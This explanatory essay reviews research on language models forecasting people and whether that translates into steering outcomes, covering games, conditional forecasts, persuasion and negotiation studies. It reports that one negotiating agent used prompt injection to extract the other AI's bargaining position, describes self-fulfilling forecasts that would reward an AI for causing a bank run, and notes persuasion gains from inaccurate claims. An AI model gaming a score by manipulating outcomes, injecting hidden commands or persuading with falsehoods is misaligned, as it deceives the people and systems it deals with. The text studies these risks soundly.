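A model that correctly identifies someone's beliefs may still mispredict their actions. Liu and colleagues also tested whether models could infer a person's preferences from a choice. GPT-4o's inferences correlated with people's at 0.97. But people, like the models, tend to assume mistakenly that others choose rationally. Because they share this mistake, a model can agree with people almost perfectly about what a choice means and still predict choices badly.

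A model may also fail to act on information it has computed. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) studied three open-weight models in repeated games, a simple form of poker, and a game of hidden identities. They trained simple formulas to estimate hidden facts, such as an opponent's card, from the activity inside the model. In four of five tests, these estimates were more accurate than the answers the model gave when asked. Acting optimally on the estimates would have improved the model's payoff in about 95% of games.

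*The internal anatomy of strategic choice in large language models* (Ferraz, Houf and Ferrea, 2026) examined four open-weight models playing 144 one-round games. The researchers could read a model's own incentive from its internal activity, but they could read the opponent's no better than chance. Three of the four models played roughly like level-1 players, who don't need to consider the opponent's payoffs. The models may still have represented the opponent's incentive in a form that the researchers' simple method couldn't detect.

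Together, these two studies suggest that models may learn an opponent's habits from past moves more easily than they predict what the opponent will do from the opponent's interests. Learning habits from past moves is much like continuing a data series.

### What a forecasting gap would show

Suppose a language model forecasts rivers well but has almost no skill at forecasting strikes. It may misread people, it may lack information that only the union has, or the outcome may be partly random. Only the first would be a failure specific to predicting people, because missing readings and chaos also limit river forecasts.

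Games are the best place to test whether a language model's prediction errors come from misunderstanding people. If a behavioral model and a language model receive the same payoff information and the behavioral model predicts people better, neither hidden information nor randomness can explain the difference. Researchers fit the behavioral model to past human choices, so for a fair comparison they should show the language model some of those choices too. They can also replace the human opponent with a program. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026) describes 40-round games against an algorithm set to reason a fixed number of steps. If a language model predicts the algorithm well but people badly, it can follow strategic reasoning but does not accurately represent how people do it.

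Researchers can test whether missing information explains poor forecasts by supplying it and seeing whether the forecasts improve. Suppose half of all unions have a large strike fund and strike 90% of the time, while the rest have a small one and strike 10% of the time. Without knowing the size of each fund, a forecaster's best option is to predict a 50% chance of a strike every time, for a Brier score of 0.25. With that information, the forecaster can score 0.09. If a model's score improves from 0.25 to 0.09 when it is given the fund sizes, it could already infer the chance of a strike from them and lacked only the figures. A model that still scores 0.25 can't make that inference.

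For real strikes, researchers could give the model confidential documents that later became public, provided that it hadn't learned the outcome in training. An easier check is to give human forecasters the same public material the model had. If they do much better than the model, missing information can't fully explain its errors.

If 70% of people choose A in a game and nothing distinguishes them in advance, the best possible Brier score for predicting each person's choice is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Zhu and colleagues had about 39 choices per game, so even a forecaster who knew that the true share was 70% would typically miss the observed share by about 7 percentage points. Estimating this limit requires repeated choices in the same game, which researchers can use by splitting the players into two random groups and predicting one group's choices from the other's.

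Nobody can rerun a strike to see how much of its outcome was random, but other forecasters' scores limit how much of a model's error randomness can explain. If a model scores 0.24 on a large set of strikes, where lower is better, and another forecaster scores 0.15 on the same set, randomness can account for at most about 0.15 of the model's score. The remaining 0.09 must come from information the model didn't have or didn't use well.

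## From forecasting people to influencing outcomes

Suppose an excellent forecaster tells an employer that a strike is 70% likely. A strike would cost the employer $10 million, and a better offer would cost $3 million whether or not the union accepts it. The employer can't decide whether to make the offer from this forecast alone, because the decision also depends on how likely a strike would be after the offer. Doing nothing has an expected cost of $7 million. If the offer cuts the chance of a strike to 30%, the expected cost falls to $6 million ($3 million plus 30% of $10 million). If it cuts the chance only to 50%, the expected cost rises to $8 million, and the employer should not make the offer.

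Steering means choosing actions that make a preferred outcome more likely, given how other agents respond. Doing this deliberately requires a forecast of what each action would lead to, a preference among the outcomes, and some power to act. A forecaster can assign an event a 70% probability without having any of these.

### Observing an event and bringing it about

A conditional forecast gives the probability of an outcome if some other event happens. It can mislead someone who is deciding whether to make that event happen. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, gives the example of the 2026 midterms. A bad economy in 2027 could be more likely given a Democratic win, even if the win does no harm, because voters may turn to the Democrats when the economy is already in trouble.

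Here is an invented version with numbers, in which the winner has no effect on the economy at all:

| | Economy already weakening | Economy sound |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of this situation | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that the Democrats win | 80% | 40% |
| Chance of a recession next year, whoever wins | 60% | 10% |

The Democrats win 60 of 100 such elections, 40 in a weakening economy and 20 in a sound one. A recession follows 24 of those 40 wins and 2 of those 20, so the chance of a recession given a Democratic win is 26/60, or 43%. For a Republican win, it is 9/40, or about 23%.

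To find out what a win causes, the forecaster has to weight the two situations by how often they occur overall, not by how often they accompany a Democratic win. The probability of a recession is then 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 10% = 35%, whichever party wins. Statisticians write this probability as P(recession | do(Democrats win)) and the earlier 43% as P(recession | Democrats win). An investor who hears that the Democrats won should use 43%, but a voter who wants to avoid a recession should vote on other grounds, because the risk is 35% under either party.

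Anyone who studies past strikes can make the same mistake. Employers tend to improve their offers when a strike looks likely, so strikes may be more common after improved offers even if every improvement made a strike less likely.

Alexander reports a suggestion from forecasting researchers that AI systems could build causal forecasts out of many conditional ones. The system would forecast the outcome for every combination of background facts, such as whether the economy was already weak or the country was at war, and then repeat each forecast with only the election result changed. Ten yes-or-no facts give 1,024 combinations, which is too many for people but only requires more computing from an AI. The method fails if the list of facts omits something that affects both the vote and the economy. It can also hide a real effect if the list includes something the election itself changes, such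 as business confidence afterward. At least one company tries something similar, but there are no studies of how well it works.

### Scoring conditional forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions around late 2025. According to Alexander, the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions, apparently because they didn't entirely understand the concept. The institute doesn't seem to have published the test, so the size of the gap is unknown. The experts Alexander spoke to expected gradual improvement rather than a sudden jump. They thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, but wouldn't guess how it compared with an average smart person.

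AI companies already sell such forecasts. FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios* describes a feature that forecasts an outcome with and without the condition, producing both forecasts together to keep them consistent. Consistency is easy to check. If a model forecasts a 30% chance of a strike after a better offer, 80% without one, and 70% overall, those forecasts imply a 20% chance of a better offer, since 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 80% = 70%. If the model elsewhere puts the chance of a better offer at 60%, at least one of its forecasts is wrong.

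Accuracy is much harder to check because history happens only once. If the employer improves the offer, nobody will see what the union would have done otherwise. The institute has therefore turned to Freeciv, a free strategy game modeled on *Civilization*, in which rival civilizations build cities, develop technologies and fight wars. Researchers can load a saved game, change one thing and continue playing.

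Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) published the first results in *ForecastBench-Sim* in June. In one pilot they switched a civilization's government to a republic, and in another they gave it 500 gold. All nine models they tested took some account of these changes. On average, each model's forecasts for the changed game were closer to that game's outcomes than its original forecasts were.

A further check on Claude Opus 4.5 was less encouraging. Its Brier score was 0.169 on ordinary questions and 0.165 when the researchers added a condition that changed nothing, but 0.360 when the condition was a switch to a republic. Lee and colleagues conclude that the model was responding to the content of the condition and not just to the word "if". But its forecasts under the switch were poor, scoring much worse than always saying 50%. Lee and colleagues describe the pilots as demonstrations, not a full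 test.

### Right direction, wrong size

A larger study, *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026), followed in November. The researchers played eight Freeciv games to turn 60 and then replayed each one 1,000 times with different random events, which gave them nearly exact probabilities to compare with the forecasts of 24 models. They asked each model for a forecast, revealed one fact about what happened later in the game, and asked again.

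When the fact mattered, the models moved their forecasts in the right direction between 86% and 94% of the time. But they often moved them by the wrong amount, so on average the new forecasts were no better than the old ones. These are the average squared gaps between the forecasts and the true probabilities after the fact was revealed:

| Forecast | Average squared gap |
|---|---|
| The 24 models | 0.119 |
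| How often similar events happened in other games | 0.064 |
| The true probability before the fact was revealed | 0.015 |

The last row shows that someone who knew the game well could have ignored the new fact and still easily beaten every model. Most of the models' error therefore came from not knowing how Freeciv games usually go, which also hurt them on ordinary questions. The models ran at their lowest available reasoning settings, so the study probably understates what they can do.

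These questions revealed facts but didn't test predictions about the effects of actions. Lee and colleagues tested such predictions by asking models how many of 5,000 people in a simulated epidemic would catch the disease if 25%, 50% or 90% of the population were vaccinated on day 21. All 23 models that answered every question beat a simple baseline that ignored the vaccine. In forecasts without a vaccine, however, only seven of the 24 models beat a standard set of epidemic equations.

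Relative to simple baselines, the models thus handled an intervention in a disease better than a new fact about rival civilizations. This fits the idea that the effects of an action are easier to predict when nobody responds strategically. But the epidemic baseline was weak, and the models' training data probably covered how vaccines slow epidemics much more than how Freeciv's programmed players behave. Those players also follow fixed rules, and the June paper acknowledges that skill at forecasting them may not carry over to opponents who adapt.

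*WhatIf-Bench* (2026) found that frontier language models were also better than specialized time-series models at forecasting data series affected by an intervention, including when the intervention took values that hadn't occurred before.

### When accuracy rewards influence

As the bank-run example showed, a forecaster can sometimes improve a Brier score by announcing an extreme probability that becomes nearly true because people respond to it. The same incentive applies when several forecasts would each make themselves exactly true. If a forecast of p makes the true probability equal to p, its expected Brier score is p(1 − p), so 50% scores 0.25 and 90% scores 0.09. Both forecasts are honest and perfectly calibrated, but a forecaster who cares only about the score will choose 90%, or better still 100%, whether or not the event is desirable.

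Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper's AI that forecasts a bank run. Their formula for the depositors' response has three forecasts that come true exactly: 10%, 60% and 90%. Putting other forecasts into the same formula gives this:

| Published forecast | Actual chance of a run | Expected Brier score |
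|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8% | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 95% | 0.054 |

An AI gets the best score by announcing that a bank run is certain, which makes one 95% likely. Announcing a 10% chance would have left the bank fairly safe but given the AI a worse score.

Forecasters have an incentive to misreport even when they have little influence. Suppose the honest forecast for a strike is 70%, and each extra point in the published forecast raises the actual chance by 0.2 points. The forecaster gets the best expected score by announcing about 77%, which raises the chance of a strike to 71%. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that every scoring rule that rewards honesty in ordinary forecasting can reward dishonesty when the forecast affects the outcome. They also proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never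 exactly honest, leaving aside forecasts of 0% and 100%. In their simulations, errors of more than 5 to 10 percentage points were common.

However, a model with this incentive won't necessarily learn to exaggerate. In the strike example, exaggerating improves the expected score only from 0.210 to 0.207, and a model would need a huge number of similar cases to learn such a small advantage from outcomes. The studies described earlier that trained models to forecast didn't create this incentive, because they used events that had already happened. The incentive would arise if a developer kept training a model on questions that resolved after people had read its forecasts.

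### Removing the incentive

Ordinary scoring rules assume that neither the forecaster nor the person asking can influence the event, as John McCarthy stated in 1956. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) quotes this assumption and examines how to score forecasts when it fails. For example, the forecaster could say how likely a bank run would be after each possible announcement, so that whoever chooses the announcement could see what it might cause.

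Changing the scoring rule helps only partly. For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues found rules that bring the best-scoring forecast arbitrarily close to honest. But these rules penalize the same error enormously more at some probabilities than at others, so a model trained with one might forecast badly where the penalties are small. The forecaster would also still prefer some self-fulfilling forecasts to others. For questions with three or more outcomes, no scoring rule can guarantee forecasts arbitrarily close to honest. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) adds audits to the model of yes-or-no forecasting and constructs a simple class of rules that discourages manipulation.

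Another approach is the repeated retraining described earlier, which fits the forecasts to the latest outcomes but never rewards the model for changing them. In the newspaper example, the model would eventually settle on a forecast that comes true, but its initial forecast would determine which one. It could therefore still cause a bank run, even though training wouldn't reward it for doing so.

The most direct remedy is to ask the AI what would happen if its forecast couldn't affect the outcome. For instance, a newspaper could seal a random tenth of its AI's forecasts until the outcomes are known, and score the AI only on those. The AI would then gain nothing by trying to influence readers. But its forecasts would describe what happens when nobody reads them, which may not be what readers need to know.

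### Rivals in Diplomacy and nuclear crises

Meta's Cicero, which plays the board game Diplomacy, is an early example of an AI that used predictions of people to influence them. In Diplomacy, seven players negotiate in private, make promises they don't have to keep, and then move at the same time. In 2022, Cicero played 40 online games against people and scored more than twice the human average. One part of the system predicted what each player would do and chose Cicero's moves, and a language model wrote messages to suit the plan. Cicero's success shows that forecasts of people can support effective action, but its designers built in a planning ability that a language model doesn't necessarily have, even if it forecasts well.

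Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three language models play rival leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises. On each turn, a model forecast its opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do, and then chose an action, which could be different. Payne rated actions on a scale that reached 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, so the forecasts could be scored by how many points they missed by:

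| Model | Average forecast error, no deadline | Wins, no deadline | Wins, with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 forecast almost as accurately as Claude but lost every game. It tended to underestimate how aggressive its opponents would be, and it stayed restrained while they escalated. The models' forecasting errors aren't strictly comparable, because each model faced different opponents. The others, for example, had to forecast GPT-5.2, which was easier to predict because it usually did what it announced.

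Deadlines reversed the results. In one game, GPT-5.2 repeatedly made threats it didn't carry out, and Gemini learned to discount them. On the last turn, Gemini forecast a conventional attack, but GPT-5.2 launched a large nuclear one, which the simulation's random accidents then turned into all-out war. GPT-5.2 gained because Gemini had misjudged it from its past behavior, which can't happen in the same way with storms because they don't bluff.

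None of the models chose any of the eight available concessions, even when losing. Forecasting an opponent accurately can't help a model find a compromise if it doesn't offer one. With so few games, the win rates are weak evidence about which model is best, but they show that a model can predict its rivals fairly well and still lose to them.

### Knowing what the other side wants

Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, tested more directly whether an agent can use what it knows about someone. Two copies of a language model negotiated the sale of a car, covering ten terms such as price, color and warranty. Each side had its own priorities, and the researchers sometimes told one side what mattered most to the other. A good negotiator could use this to give up something cheap in return for something valuable. These are the average results, where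 0 is no better than walking away and 1 is ideal:

| Who knew the other side's priorities | Buyer's result | Seller's result |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 |

Telling the seller what the buyer wanted helped the buyer. The seller did not gain, and its small loss could be due to chance. The models' written reasoning showed that they understood the information, but the seller used it to please the buyer without asking for much in return. The final price depended much more on the first price mentioned than on how much either side cared about price.

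The researchers then required each agent to plan a trade before every offer, stating what it would give up and what it would ask for in return. The deals became no more efficient, and informed agents reached agreement less often. The main experiment shows that a model can have information about what someone wants and still be unable to benefit from it. It used Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from 2025, so stronger models may do better.

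Better instructions can supply some of the missing strategy. In *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025), 253 people wrote instructions for negotiating agents, all of which ran on the small model GPT-4o-mini. The agents negotiated with each other about 120,000 times over furniture, apartment leases and job offers. Agents with warm instructions reached more deals but got less out of each one, while agents with dominant instructions got more out of the deals they made.

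The agent that claimed the most value for itself used prompt injection. It hid commands in its messages that made the other agent reveal its bargaining position, then kept pressing for terms at least that good. Unlike the car seller, this agent had a clear plan for using what it knew. But it got the information by exploiting a weakness in the other AI rather than by understanding that AI, and other agents rated it among the worst to deal with.

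The overall winner prepared at length before each negotiation by working out its own goals and limits, considering what the other side might want, and comparing strategies. It reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations and ranked near the top both for the value it claimed and for how satisfied the other side was. Predicting the other side was one part of that preparation, so the result can't show how much the prediction contributed.

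### Persuasion

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 76,977 people in the UK in which AI tried to change participants' minds about political issues. Giving the AI information about the person it was trying to persuade, such as their initial opinion and the reasons for it, added only 0.43 points to the average shift on a 100-point scale. Telling it to concentrate on facts and evidence added 2.3 points compared with just telling it to be persuasive. Methods that made the AI more persuasive also tended to make its claims less accurate.

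Later experiments compared AI with skilled people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, and let them choose the issues and prepare in advance. The AI still shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In a separate trial, AI persuasion raised the average charity donation from a £1 bonus by 21 pence, compared with a chat about something else. Professional fundraisers raised it by about 7 pence.

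The AI's main advantage was volume. It wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 and took a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. Among people who answered again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

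These results weaken the idea that an AI must predict individuals well to influence them. If a message persuades one in ten readers on average, someone who sends it to a million people will change about 100,000 minds without knowing whose. But in the 2025 experiments, a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a written message from the same model, perhaps partly because the AI could answer each person's objections.

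In one part of the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues used 56,283 conversations to train a model to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. The persuading AI then wrote at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one predicted to change the person's opinion most. This made open-source models 2.3 points more persuasive on average, but leading commercial models only about 0.6 points more persuasive. The result is direct evidence that better forecasts of people's reactions can make an AI more influential, though the gain was modest.

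### Does skill at forecasting imply skill at steering?

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that intelligence consists of predicting the world and steering it. Prediction helps with steering because an agent that can predict the results of each possible action can pick the one whose results it prefers. The book's online companion, *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, explains that a good way to train an AI to predict is to reward it according to the logarithm of the probability it gave to the truth. Steering has no such universal score because it depends on what the agent is trying to achieve. Two excellent forecasters with the same evidence should agree about a strike, but a union and an employer who are both excellent at steering will push for opposing outcomes.

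A column in the Indian newspaper Mint argues that today's AI systems predict very well but struggle to steer outcomes. The car negotiations support this, but the persuasion trials don't, because the AI changed more minds than world-champion debaters did.

The argument for a link is strongest when the forecasts are about the effects of the agent's own actions. The persuading AI had forecasts of this kind when it chose among 12 replies. The car seller knew what the buyer wanted, but that isn't a forecast of how the buyer would respond to a particular counteroffer. Most of the forecasting questions that AI systems have become good at aren't about the effects of their own actions either. A model could accurately estimate how often threatened strikes go ahead without being able to predict which offer would prevent one.

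Success at influencing outcomes doesn't imply skill at forecasting either. A company can send 20 versions of an advertisement, see which sells most, and use it everywhere without predicting anyone's response. This works when failed attempts do little harm and results come quickly. It helps a government much less in a nuclear crisis, where it can't test several ultimatums before choosing one.

Forecasters may also lack the means to act. A hurricane model can predict a storm's path five days ahead but can't move the storm. An AI that only gives a researcher the probability of a strike can't improve the employer's offer or write to the union's members, although its forecasts can still affect people who read them. Giving the same AI an email account and authority to negotiate wouldn't make its forecasts more accurate, but it would give the AI far more power over whether the strike happens.
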